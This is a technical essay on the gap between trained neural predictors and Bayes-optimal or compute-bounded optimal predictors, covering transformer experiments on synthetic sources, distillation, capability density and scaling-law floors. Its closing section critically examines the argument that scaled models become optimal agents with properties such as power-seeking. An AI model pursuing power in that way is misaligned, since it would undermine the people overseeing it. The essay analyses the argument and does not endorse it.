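*Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2019) used an early version of the method, with accuracy as the score instead of log loss. One of its sources always produces an even number of ones between two zeros. If the number of ones since the last zero is odd, the next symbol must be a one; otherwise, zero and one are equally likely. A predictor needs only one bit of memory for this, and Marzen and Crutchfield showed that a recurrent network with a single node could predict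 the source optimally. Yet the networks they trained, with up to 121 nodes, did slightly worse than the best predictor. Across more than a thousand small sources, the best recurrent network fell short by as much as 5%. (The abstract's figure of up to 50% does not match the results in the paper.) The running budget can't explain the shortfall on a source that needs one bit of memory, but undertraining could, because each network trained on only 2,500 symbols.

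### How close transformers come

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, applied the method to transformers with two to eight layers. For their simplest source, a coin, they trained one model on coins with a bias of 20% or 80% and another on coins with any bias, then tested both on 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 tosses, the first model's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower. The corresponding Bayes predictors differed by 2.290 bits, so the first model gained almost exactly the advantage that a Bayes predictor gets from knowing that only two biases are possible.

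The other sources have up to 64 distinct tokens, and the next token depends only on the current one through a table of probabilities. Within each family, the rows of this table are related, so a predictor that uses the relation needs much less data. In one family, every token stands for a pair of coordinates, each with eight values, and the two coordinates change independently. A predictor that ignores this has to estimate 4,032 free probabilities from the sequence, while one that uses it has to estimate 112. In the "shared base" family, every row is a distorted copy of one popularity ranking, so the tokens that follow one token help to predict what follows another.

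| Source family | Largest gap to Bayes, two layers (bits) | Largest gap, bigger models (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, known encoding | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (four layers) |
| Pairs, hidden encoding | 0.13 in both runs | 0.025 and 0.022 (eight layers, more training) |
| Unrelated rows | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 (four layers) |
| Shared base, first 64 tokens | 0.217 and 0.220 | 0.007 and 0.005 (eight layers, more training) |
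| Mixture of three families, first four tokens | 0.020 and 0.019 | 0.008 and 0.007 (four layers) |

Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two training runs. The four-layer models had the same amount of training as the two-layer ones, so in those rows most of the improvement comes from the extra size.

The gaps are usually largest partway through a sequence. After a few tokens, the best prediction is close to an average over the family, and after many it is close to the observed frequencies. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the rule for combining the two is hardest to imitate in between. With two layers, the gap on pairs with a known encoding had shrunk to less than 0.01 bits by the 1,024th token.

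The hidden-encoding source is harder because its encoding changes with every sequence. Each of its 16 tokens stands for a pair made of a two-valued and an eight-valued coordinate, and a predictor has to work out which tokens belong together while it reads. The Bayes predictor adds up the evidence for all 259,459,200 possible encodings. Its total loss over 1,024 predictions is 27.5 bits higher than it would be if it knew the encoding from the start.

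Feder and Urbanke also compare each predictor with an oracle that knows θ, and call the extra loss "regret". At the last position, the results were as follows:

| Predictor | Parameters | Training sequences | Loss above the oracle (two runs) | Gap to Bayes | Gap to Bayes, averaged over the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.53 million | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 | 0.105, 0.096 | 0.106, 0.103 |
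| Two layers | 0.53 million | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 | 0.091, 0.082 | 0.097, 0.096 |
| Four layers | 3.4 million | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 | 0.071, 0.037 | 0.092, 0.055 |
| Four layers | 3.4 million | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 | 0.069, 0.019 | 0.087, 0.036 |
| Eight layers | 25.8 million | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 | 0.002, 0.002 | 0.009, 0.008 |
| Bayes | | | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |

A predictor that estimated the probabilities for each of the 16 tokens separately, without using pairs, would be 0.124 bits above the oracle. The two-layer models did about as well, which suggests that they made little use of the hidden structure.

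### Separating the parts of the gap

The eight-layer models averaged less than 0.01 bits above Bayes on this source. None of the three parts of the excess loss can be negative, so each part is also below 0.01 bits here.

A large gap can come from undertraining or from a model that is too small. The eight-layer models have 48 times as many parameters as the two-layer ones, so their running budget is roughly 48 times as large. In the main comparison they also had four times the training data and a different learning-rate schedule. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that the three changed together. We therefore can't tell from the improvement, from 0.143 to 0.040 bits, how much the small models lost to undertraining and how much to their size.

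With four times the data, the two-layer gap at the last position fell only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits in the first run, which Feder and Urbanke interpret as a floor set by the network's size. If the removable part of the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the data, as their theory suggests, unlimited data would remove only 0.005 of the remaining 0.091 bits. If it shrinks with the data exponent of the refitted Chinchilla formula, 0.366, unlimited data would remove 0.022 bits. However, these longer runs kept the learning rate at its final low value for the last three quarters of training, while the eight-layer models lowered theirs gradually throughout. Some of the apparent floor could therefore come from taking steps that were too small.

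The ratio of tokens to parameters does not help detect undertraining here. The two-layer models trained on 12,000 to 49,000 tokens per parameter and the eight-layer models on about 1,000, all far above Chinchilla's 20, but doubling the training of the eight-layer models cut their gap at the last position by more than half.

The four-layer runs allow a firmer conclusion. Two runs with the same size, data and schedule ended 0.069 and 0.019 bits above Bayes. The second model fits the first one's running budget, so the bounded-optimal predictor for that budget must be at least as good as the second model. At least 0.050 bits of the first model's gap therefore comes from training that failed to find a better model of the same size, not from the running budget.

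An experiment designed to separate the parts would go as follows:

1. Fix the size of the network, which fixes the running budget, and repeat the experiment for several sizes.
2. Train each size from scratch on more and more data, with several random starts and a learning-rate schedule matched to each run's length, until doubling the data no longer lowers the loss. A synthetic source never runs out of fresh data. The drop from a shorter run to this plateau is the shorter run's undertraining gap.
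3. Subtract the Bayes loss from the plateau. What remains is the recipe gap plus the cost of the running budget.
4. Write the best program one can for the same budget, by any method. If it beats the network, the difference is a minimum for the recipe gap. The program's own distance from Bayes is a maximum for the cost of the running budget.

The last step needs ingenuity, but the hidden-encoding source shows that it is possible. A two-layer model uses about a million operations per token. With that budget, a program could keep a table of how often each token has followed each other token and score encodings against it, at about 600 operations each. It couldn't try all 259 million encodings, but at every token it could test every swap of two labels in its current best guess about 14 times over. By the end of the sequence, a predictor that knew the encoding would beat the Bayes predictor by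 only 0.0005 bits per token. If this kind of search usually found the right encoding, nearly all of the two-layer gap at the last position would be a recipe gap. That is a guess until somebody writes the program and measures its loss.

For one resource, memory, theory can supply the bounded reference. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, study machines that keep a fixed number of states while they read a known source. Let Π be the true next-token distribution, Z the machine's state, $\bar{\Pi}$ the average of Π over all histories that lead to that state, and q(Z) the machine's prediction. The excess loss splits exactly:

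$$\mathbb{E}\,D(\Pi \,\|\, q(Z)) = \mathbb{E}\,D(\Pi \,\|\, \bar{\Pi}) + \mathbb{E}\,D(\bar{\Pi} \,\|\, q(Z))$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra loss from predicting with the second distribution when the first is true. The first term on the right is the loss from information missing from the state, which training to read the state better cannot remove. The second is the loss from reading the state badly. For the two-toss coin machine stopped early, these terms are 0.133 and 0.010 bits.

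Feng and Meng then work out how much memory a given accuracy requires. For a simple source with two hidden states, each tenfold cut in the allowed excess loss per token takes a fixed number of extra bits of memory. Other tasks need much more. If each bit of a sequence is a noisy copy of the one n places earlier, the number of ones among the last n bits takes about log₂ n bits to write down. But keeping that count accurate as new bits arrive takes memory proportional to n, because each update requires the value of the bit leaving the window. These results cover only the memory part of a running budget, because they do not limit the computation between tokens.

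Exact references also become impractical for larger sources. Feder and Urbanke's models have at most 26 million parameters and their sources use at most 64 distinct tokens, whereas Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If they had hidden the encoding of their 64-token source, computing the exact reference would have required a sum over about 4 × 10⁷⁹ encodings. Their reference has no limit on its computation, so comparing a model with it cannot show whether the recipe is poor or the budget is too small.

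### Optimal only for the training source

The Bayes predictor is optimal for the family of sources it assumes. Feder and Urbanke tested it outside that family by taking the source of pairs with a known encoding and randomly shuffling the 64 labels. Shuffling does not make the source less predictable. A predictor given the source's probabilities would lose 3.11 bits per token on average when those probabilities are moderately concentrated. But the transformer and the Bayes predictor both still decoded each label as the pair it represented in training, and the coordinates of those decoded pairs no longer change independently.

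The Bayes predictor can only fit two independent chains, however long the sequence. Let $A_t$ and $B_t$ be the two coordinates that it reads off token t, and let H be entropy. With enough tokens, its extra loss settles at

$$\underbrace{H(A_{t+1} \mid A_t) + H(B_{t+1} \mid B_t)}_{\text{lowest loss with two separate chains}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(A_{t+1}, B_{t+1} \mid A_t, B_t)}_{\text{lowest loss of any predictor}}$$

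The difference is the information that two separate chains can't use. Feder and Urbanke calculated a limit of 2.237 bits before looking at the network. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes predictor was at 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer at 2.309. With enough tokens, a simple table of transition counts would beat both.

On data from outside the training family, the network can have a lower loss than the Bayes predictor. Feder and Urbanke tested the transformer trained on 20% and 80% coins on a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. The Bayes predictor settled on the 20% coin, and its loss was 0.151 bits per toss above the minimum possible. The transformer's was 0.130 above. In another test, the coin switched from 20% to 80% after 128 tosses. A hundred tosses after the switch, the transformer's loss was 0.174 bits per toss lower than the Bayes predictor's, but 28 tosses later it was 0.03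 higher. Neither lead is much evidence of the network's quality, because its training never rewarded it for handling such cases well.

Three more tests compared the network's behaviour with predictions from the Bayes calculation:

- Changing the probabilities of both coordinates partway through a sequence should cost twice as much as changing one. Twice the cost of one change was 0.345 bits, and the measured cost of two was 0.350.
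- When a token appears for the first time, nothing is known about what follows it. In the shared-base family, Bayes can still use the other rows, and at one setting it gained 0.799 bits over a uniform guess. The transformer gained 0.793. Where the rows were unrelated, both predicted almost uniformly.
- Repeating whatever followed the current token last time should help only if the order of the tokens carries information. At one setting, using the order gained Bayes 0.262 bits and the transformer 0.263. Where order carried no information, looking for it made both slightly worse.

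The agreement is impressive given that nobody fitted the numbers to the networks. But, as Feder and Urbanke point out, it does not show that the networks perform the Bayesian calculation.

### Different calculations, similar predictions

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined that calculation in one-layer transformers. The data source moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of three tokens, with probabilities that depend on the state. The exact method keeps a belief (a probability for each hidden state) and updates it after every token. Each update starts from the previous belief, but a single attention layer has to combine all the earlier tokens at once.

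They found that attention adds up a separate correction for each token:

$$\text{belief} = \Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position d, and $z_s$ is the token at position s. Each correction is what its token would imply if it were the only one observed. In one tested setting, each token points to one state with 60% probability, and a token's influence is multiplied by 0.55 with each step. After five identical tokens, the sum gives a 90% probability for the matching state, while exact Bayes gives 81%. The sum is overconfident because it counts each token as fresh evidence, even when earlier tokens have already made the same state likely. The feed-forward layer after attention corrects most of this error, and the network's final internal state closely matches the exact Bayesian beliefs.

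The architecture can also keep a network from matching the best predictor. If the source changes state often enough, a token's influence alternates between positive and negative with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one attention head (one set of such weights) predicted noticeably worse. A second head fixed the problem. In the usual design the heads divide a fixed width between them, so a second one adds little to the compute needed to run the network, and a gap like this comes mostly from the recipe. The evidence is limited to single-layer networks and one small family of sources.

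An internal difference from Bayes need not cost anything in prediction. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?*, proved this for a source that switches between K hidden states with a small probability q and emits noisy measurements. They compared the exact update with a simpler formula. For two states, if h is the log-odds of the first state, the formula allows for a possible switch by replacing h with

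$$L \tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-2q)\,h}{L}\right), \qquad L = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With a switching probability of one in a million and log-odds of 6.9, the exact update leaves the log-odds at about 6.9, and the formula lowers them to 6.4. The resulting probabilities are 99.90% and 99.83%, and using the formula increases the expected loss by 0.00016 nats. With a switching probability of one in a trillion and log-odds of 13.8, the two updates differ by 1.0 instead of 0.5, but the extra loss falls to less than a millionth of a nat. As switching becomes rarer, the difference between the updates grows without limit and the extra loss goes to zero. Wen and colleagues prove that the average extra loss over whole sequences from the source also goes to zero, for sequences whose length grows as the logarithm of 1/q.

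A recipe gap is a difference in loss, so showing that a network updates its beliefs by the wrong rule does not establish one. The theorem concerns two formulas that Wen and colleagues wrote down, and their experiments did not establish that trained networks behave the same way. They wanted a network to close at least half the distance between a crude filter and the simpler formula at five of six switching rates. Their main trained network, a recurrent design called Mamba, did so at four. On sequences much longer than those in training, it did so at only two, and a smaller version did so at none.

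## Estimating the gap for real language models

For ordinary text, researchers know neither the entropy nor the best program for a given running budget. But they can compare the many trained models. When one model predicts better than another with the same running budget, the worse model's gap is at least the difference between them.

### The lower-bound rule

Take two models, A and B, and measure their log losses on the same text. Suppose B needs no more operations or memory per token than A. B is then one of the programs that fit A's running budget, so the bounded-optimal predictor for that budget does at least as well as B:

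$$L_A - L_{\text{bounded}} \;\ge\; L_A - L_B$$

If B's loss is 0.10 nats lower, A is at least 0.10 nats worse than the bounded-optimal predictor. That figure covers the undertraining gap and the recipe gap together. A bound on the recipe gap alone has to leave out whatever A could have gained from unlimited text:

$$\text{recipe gap of A} \;\ge\; (L_A - L_B) - \text{undertraining gap of A}$$

The refitted Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's undertraining gap at about 0.075 nats. If another model of the same size beat Chinchilla by 0.10 nats, more training text could explain only about 0.075 of that, so the recipe gap would be at least about 0.025 nats. A lead of 0.05 nats would not show a recipe gap, because more text alone could explain it.

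The two models can be trained on different text. The running problem puts no limit on training, so B counts even if its developers used better data. Using the same text matters only for explaining what caused the difference.

The test text must be the same for both models and absent from their training data. If B's developers trained on the test documents, B's low loss there is poor evidence about other text from the same source. When the models use different tokenizers, the comparison should be in bits per byte. Random error is a smaller problem. If the difference between the two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average difference over a million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.001 nats.

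The rule gives no useful upper limit on the gap. If nobody has built a better model for A's budget, the rule's lower bound is zero, and the true gap could still be large. Log loss is never negative, so Chinchilla's gap can't exceed its own expected loss of 1.97 nats, but that limit is hardly informative. Similarly, measured losses show only that the entropy of the text is no higher than the lowest of them.

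Often B is smaller than A and only matches its loss. The rule then gives a bound of zero nats, even though B uses only part of A's budget. Converting the unused part into nats requires an assumption about how B's recipe would scale. In the refitted formula, going from 35 billion to 70 billion parameters lowers the size term from 0.103 to 0.081 nats. So if a 35-billion-parameter rival matched Chinchilla's loss and its recipe scaled the same way, a 70-billion-parameter version would have a loss about 0.022 nats lower than Chinchilla's.

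### Distillation at a fixed size

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, instead of training it only on the token that actually came next. The compute needed to run the student stays the same, so distillation is a way to look for better parameters in a network of fixed size.

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, from a team at Apple, contains the best-controlled comparison. The team trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, a public collection of English web text. Each teacher learned from a different part of the collection than its students. The team then compared each student with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, by measuring log loss on the same held-out text. The two models therefore needed the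 same computation to run, and only the student required extra computation, for its teacher.

Distillation usually beat ordinary training when the amount of text was modest. At 20 tokens per parameter, students with 198 million parameters beat the ordinary model of the same size whichever teacher they had. Among students with 1.82 billion parameters, only those whose teachers were trained with the most computation (about 10²¹ operations) did. With more text, ordinary training caught up with distillation and then overtook it, though this took more text for larger students. In the team's fitted equations, a student with unlimited text reaches the same loss as an ordinary model with unlimited text only if it has the best possible teacher, and otherwise its loss is higher.

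This means that the advantage of distillation is evidence of undertraining and not of a recipe gap. The team's law for ordinary training has the same form as the one from Videau and colleagues:

$$L(N,D) = 1.220 + \left(\frac{3355}{N^{0.408}} + \frac{18186}{D^{0.431}}\right)^{0.452}$$

For a model with 546 million parameters, this law gives a loss of 2.51 nats at 20 tokens per parameter and 2.18 with unlimited text, so the undertraining gap is 0.33 nats. The team reports a loss of 2.42 for a distilled student of this size whose teacher had 1.82 billion parameters. If that student also had 20 tokens per parameter, as students did in the neighbouring experiments, it beat ordinary training by about 0.09 nats, a little over a quarter of the undertraining gap. By the same law, an ordinary model would need about 49 tokens per parameter to match it. Because the student's loss was still above 2.18,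 the comparison gives a lower bound of zero on the recipe gap.

Another comparison in the study gives a much larger lower bound on the gap. The team distilled a student of the same size from the same teacher with two measures of mismatch. The usual one penalizes the student for giving a low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. The reversed one penalizes it for giving a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The losses were 2.42 nats with the usual measure and 2.70 with the reversed one, so the second student was at least 0.28 nats worse than the bounded-optimal predictor. A poor choice of training objective can raise the loss by more than any of the undertraining gaps estimated for Chinchilla.

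Distillation and ordinary training end at the same loss, but this doesn't show that either found the best model of that size. Both methods use gradient descent on the same network, so both could miss the same better solution. The team expects the losses to match because distillation doesn't change which functions the student can express.

There is also some evidence that students don't learn all they could from a good teacher. Beyond a certain point, teachers whose predictions were closer to the truth produced worse students. The team reproduced this in a simple mathematical model, in which a strong teacher uses some of its limited capacity for patterns the student can't represent and represents the learnable ones less well. A student that doesn't improve with a better teacher therefore hasn't necessarily reached the limit for its size.

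### Rising capability per parameter

A comparison of models released at different times covers many more changes of recipe, but with less control. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers get out of each parameter. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}(S)}{N}$$

where N is the model's actual size, S is its score on a set of tests, and $\hat{N}(S)$ is the size that a reference model would need for the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

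Reference models don't exist at every size, so Xiao and colleagues estimated $\hat{N}$ from two fitted curves. They trained small reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then fitted a curve to the results that predicts the loss on test answers from model size and the amount of training text. Most of these models were too weak to get meaningful scores, so the team used stronger open models to fit a second curve that predicts the score from the loss. Inverting both curves converts a score into an effective size, assuming the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

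They applied this to 29 open models released since 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, has 35% as many parameters as Mistral 7B, released four months earlier, but did about as well.

The lower-bound rule applies only loosely here. The comparison holds the number of parameters fixed, which is a reasonable proxy for memory and for operations per token. But on three of the five tests the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the computation per answer also depended on how much they wrote. The developers also used different training text. The tests were the same for every model, but they measure a score rather than log loss, and a developer can raise a score by training on text that resembles the tests.

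Density also combines the effect of undertraining with the effects of all other factors. Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens instead of the reference's 1 trillion and changes nothing else. Its density would be about 2.7 by the refitted Chinchilla formula, which is nearly five months' progress at Xiao and colleagues' rate.

Longer training can't explain the whole trend, though. Within one recipe, a model trained on unlimited text can match a Chinchilla-style model at most about seven times its size. Density that doubles every 3.3 months grows sevenfold in a little over nine months, and the trend covers almost two years. If the measured trend is roughly right, part of it must come from a better recipe, meaning better architectures, training methods or text, or from training text that more closely resembles the tests.

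More recent models give a different result on factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) covers 100 models with published parameters, released between September 2023 and June 2026. It assumes that facts, unlike skills, can't be compressed much, so a model's factual knowledge should depend mainly on its size. A model ten times larger answered about 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly, and size alone accounted for 82% of the variation between models.

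If density on these questions had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 points a year. The measured gain was 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models did improve on reasoning tests from 2024 to 2026, and the study attributes this to better use of the parameters that hold language and procedures.

We would expect a flat trend if current models already stored facts almost as compactly as possible, or if all the developers used similar networks and training and none had found a better way to store facts. The rule can't distinguish these cases, because in both, no model of the same size does better. The newest small models give a lower bound on the older models' gap that is close to zero for facts and positive for reasoning. Predicting ordinary text requires both, so the improvement in log loss at a fixed size is probably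 smaller than the improvement in reasoning scores suggests.

### Quantization and pruning

Developers can also shrink a model after training it. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning removes the parameters that seem to matter least. People often infer that if a model performs almost as well after shrinking, its developers must have wasted much of its budget.

For quantization, the inference depends on the unit of the budget. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and would take up 35 at four bits, so a 280-billion-parameter model stored at four bits would fit in 140 gigabytes. By the refitted formula, the larger model's size term is about 0.050 nats, compared with 0.081 for Chinchilla, so its loss would be 0.031 nats lower with the same training text. If storing the parameters at four bits adds less than 0.031 nats, the larger model would still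 have a lower loss, and Chinchilla has a gap for its memory budget.

But the larger model also needs 560 billion operations per token, four times as many as Chinchilla, so it doesn't fit a budget stated in operations unless low-precision operations count for less. Quantization alone gives no lower bound for such a budget, because it shrinks the file without reducing the number of operations.

Comparing a model before and after quantization is otherwise clean, because the model and its training text are the same. The comparison should use log loss on ordinary text. Benchmark scores that hardly change are weaker evidence, because they may not reflect a change of 0.03 nats.

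Pruning reduces operations as well as memory, provided the machine can skip the missing parameters. If a pruned model with half the parameters had the same loss as the original, a program using half the budget would do as well. But when Xiao and colleagues compared some models with pruned or distilled versions, the smaller version usually had a lower density than the original.

Suppose that an 8-billion-parameter model has a density of 2, and that pruning it to 4 billion parameters lowers the density to 1.5. The pruned model then performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch would perform like an 8-billion-parameter reference model if it had a density of 2. The difference is evidence of a gap in the pruned model but not in the original, because the original isn't compared with another model of its own size.

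| Evidence | Running cost equal? | Training text equal? | Same test? | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled and ordinary models in *Distillation Scaling Laws* | Yes | Yes, apart from the teacher's share | Yes, log loss on held-out text | Mostly the undertraining gap |
| Older and newer models in Xiao and colleagues | Parameters only | No | Same questions, but scores | Undertraining and recipe gaps mixed, in effective parameters |
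| Fact questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Parameters only | No | Same questions, but scores | Close to zero for facts |
| Quantized and original model | Less memory, same number of operations | Yes | Only if someone measures log loss | The gap for a memory budget |
| Pruned model and a model trained at the smaller size | Yes, if the machine skips the removed parameters | Often not | Usually scores | The gap of the pruned model |

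### Training efficiency and price are different quantities

Published figures for "algorithmic progress" usually report how much less training computation developers need to reach a given level of performance, or how much less users pay for it. Neither measures the computation needed to run a model, so using these figures as direct evidence about the gap repeats the confusion between the training problem and the running problem.

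Suppose a new training method is worth ten times as much training computation. If a developer keeps the model at Chinchilla's size and uses the gain like ten times as much text, the data term falls from 0.075 to about 0.032 nats, which lowers the loss by 0.043 nats. No gain of this kind, however large, can lower the loss by more than 0.075 nats. If the developer builds a larger model instead, the loss falls by about 0.053 nats, but running the model takes about three times as many operations. A tenfold gain in training efficiency may therefore only slightly change what a 70-billion-parameter model can do.

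Other gains do affect the running problem. A better architecture can lower the size term, which would also save training computation. How much of the saving comes from a lower size term can't be determined from the training figure alone.

Prices depend on even more factors. Xiao and colleagues report that the cost of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of 266.7 between January 2023 and the end of 2024. At their doubling time, smaller models would account for a factor of about 125 over those 23 months. The rest would have to come from cheaper chips, more efficient serving or lower profit margins, none of which affects how well a program could predict with a fixed number of operations.

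### What the fitted floor measures

We could read the distance off a scaling law, without these comparisons, only if its floor E were the entropy of the text. In that case, the refitted Chinchilla formula would put Chinchilla 0.157 nats from the Bayes-optimal predictor, and closer still to the bounded-optimal one.

But nobody has measured a loss at E. E is the value that one recipe's losses seem to be approaching, so it includes the loss from any patterns that the recipe doesn't learn at any size.

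The fitted floor also changes with the training set-up, while the entropy of a text does not. *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports a floor of 1.220 nats, which is lower than Hoffmann's, and suggests that the cause is its rule for setting initial values and learning rates in networks of different widths. The two studies used different text, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But if the floor does depend on how developers set the learning rate, it can't be a property of English.

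The two laws also give very different distances from the floor. With Chinchilla's size and token count, the distillation team's law puts the model 0.52 nats above the floor, more than three times the 0.157 nats from the refitted formula. The undertraining gaps are closer together, at 0.12 and 0.075 nats respectively. The estimated gain from more text is therefore reasonably stable, but the estimated gap that would remain is not.

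Even with one formula and one set of runs, the data don't determine the curve well. The usual fitting method starts a search from a few thousand combinations of constants and keeps whichever result is closest to the measured losses. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined how much the constants could differ from that result and still match the measurements at least as well. They used four collections of training runs, including the Chinchilla runs and a set from Meta's Llama 3, and extended each curve to 300 times the largest training budget in its collection.

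The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these equally good curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. The true range is at least this wide, and may be wider, because Mlodozeniec and Frei's search may have missed more extreme curves. But part of the spread comes from poor optimization. The usual method's results had errors 2% to 180% above the smallest achievable, and a more thorough search for the best fit would exclude some of the alternatives.

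For the Chinchilla runs, 300 times the largest budget is about 9 × 10²³ operations, only one and a half times what it took to train Chinchilla. This ambiguity therefore affects models of Chinchilla's size as well as much larger ones. By the refitted formula, a 14-fold difference in computation at that scale corresponds to a loss difference of roughly 0.05 to 0.09 nats, about as much as Chinchilla's estimated undertraining gap.

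Their synthetic example is more worrying for anyone who interprets E. They invented a curve with no floor, where the loss falls steadily towards zero but more slowly after a certain budget. They took ten points from it, added 2% noise, and fitted the usual formula, which has a floor. Two of the fits matched the points almost equally well, but their estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

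They also calculated the range of predictions from every fit within 1% of the best. At 300 times the largest budget, the range was 0.120 to 0.239. The invented curve, calculated from their formula, is at about 0.045 there, below the entire range. A fit without a floor couldn't have stayed as high as 0.120, so all of these fits treated a slowdown as an approach to a limit and included a floor that didn't exist.

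Real losses may not behave like the invented ones, and the entropy of text is above zero. But the example shows that a close fit is not evidence that the floor is real. If real training also slows down for a while before improving further, E is too high and every distance calculated from it is too small.

### Are the remaining gains shrinking?

Some people expect the gap to be small because researchers have searched hard for something better. They argue that each year without a replacement for the current approach lowers the probability that a much better algorithm exists, and that evolution, another very long search, also produced general learning in neural networks in several unrelated lineages. They can accept that transformers aren't quite the best design and still think little remains to be found.

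The reasoning about search is valid in principle. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a much better recipe exists. Suppose also that, if it exists, researchers have a 20% chance of finding it each year. After five years without success, the chance that it exists falls to about 25%.

The calculation requires five years without success, however, and there seems to have been progress in that time. Xiao and colleagues found that density grew about 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT, and the 2026 study of factual knowledge also found that reasoning ability per parameter kept rising until this year. Only the flat trend for facts looks like a search that has stopped producing gains. Finding only small gains within one approach would be evidence against large ones, but halving model size every few months isn't a small gain for someone with a fixed running budget, if it applies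 to prediction as well as to test scores.

The search has also been narrow, since most developers try variations on the transformer and its training recipe, and use gradient descent to train them. Years of this work provide almost no evidence about programs that gradient descent would never find. If progress does level off, the reason may be that good recipes have become harder to find, and a large gap could remain.

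Evolution is even weaker evidence. It selected animals for survival and reproduction, and their brains had to grow from a genome, run on little energy and learn within one lifetime, all of which favours efficient learning. A predictor for a fixed running budget can come from any amount of training, so the best way to learn under evolution's constraints needn't be close to the best program to run. The argument from evolution is more persuasive as a forecast of what researchers will find in the next few years than as an estimate of the gap.

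The lower-bound rule can reveal a gap only in retrospect. When Mistral 7B came out in September 2023, nobody could have used MiniCPM, a later model, to show that it had a gap. The best current model for any running budget has a lower bound of zero only because nothing has beaten it yet.

We can estimate a gap for that model only by extrapolating from what happened to earlier ones. If density doubles once more, a model half the size will match today's best. For a model like Chinchilla, the new recipe would then lower the log loss by about 0.022 nats at full size, if it scales like the old one. This estimate assumes that the trend in test scores continues and that log loss follows it. The fact questions are a reason to doubt the second assumption, and nobody can check the first until the next models arrive.

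## Checking arguments that scaling produces near-optimal agents

The size of the gap matters most when somebody uses a model's supposed optimality to predict how it will behave. Researchers have proved theorems about optimal agents, which are systems that choose the best possible actions for some goal, and about agents that come close. If the largest language models were nearly optimal, these theorems might describe them. The argument has three steps:

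1. Developers make their largest models compute-optimal.
2. Theorems establish that optimal agents, or agents with low regret, have certain properties, such as containing a model of their environment or tending to seek power.
3. The largest models therefore have those properties.

Regret is how much worse a decision-maker does, in expected payoff, than the best one available for the same task. (Feder and Urbanke used the word for extra log loss, which is a different quantity.)

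This argument is a reconstruction. The published arguments below contain pieces of it, but none makes it outright. It is worth checking because a reader who sees "compute-optimal" in one paper and "optimal agent" in another can easily connect the two.

### Four changes of meaning

Between the first step and the last, "optimal" has to change its meaning in four ways:

| | What compute-optimal training provides | What the theorems need |
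|---|---|---|
| Budget | The best use of a fixed amount of training computation | The best behaviour when the agent runs, usually with no limit on computation |
| Set searched | Model sizes and token counts within one recipe | Every possible way of choosing actions |
| Objective | Low log loss on text | High payoff from actions |
| Closeness | A small excess loss, at best | No regret, or a small regret |

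A training-compute-optimal model could still improve with more training text, and a better recipe can beat it with the same compute at run time. The theorems set an even stricter standard than being the best predictor for a fixed running budget, because most of them compare an agent with every possible rival, including rivals that no computer could run in time. It is an open question whether a bounded-optimal agent would have the properties in the theorems.

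The first step is also false for overtrained models such as Llama 3 8B. Overtraining brought that model closer to the best model of its size, but this is a reason to drop the word "compute-optimal", not a defence of the argument.

The change of objective is easy to miss because good predictions are useful for making decisions. Log loss measures how much probability a model gave to what a writer wrote next, whether or not the writer made a good choice. Suppose a puzzle has two possible moves, one that always wins and one that always loses, and 60% of the people in the training text chose the winning move. The Bayes-optimal predictor gives that move a probability of 60%. If a developer uses the predictor as a player by sampling its next move, it wins 60% of its games, so its regret is 0.4 even though its excess loss is zero.

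The developer could do better by always playing the most probable move, which wins every game. This works only because most of the writers chose the winning move. If only 40% of them had, the same method would lose every game, even though the model's predictions would still be perfect.

### What published arguments claim

The writer Gwern made one of the best-known arguments for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3. He writes that neural networks generalize as they absorb data and computation, "becoming more Bayesian as problems get harder". He suggests that a large network contains a vast number of smaller models whose errors average out, which favours simple solutions, and that training on many tasks gives the network useful prior expectations about new ones. He claims that large networks are more Bayesian than small ones, but does not estimate how far they are from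 the Bayes-optimal predictor.

Gwern also discusses what he calls the pretraining thesis, that a model has to learn logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of the world to predict people's writing as well as possible, because the writing depends on them. He estimates that people can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and argues that a model with the same loss would have to understand what it reads.

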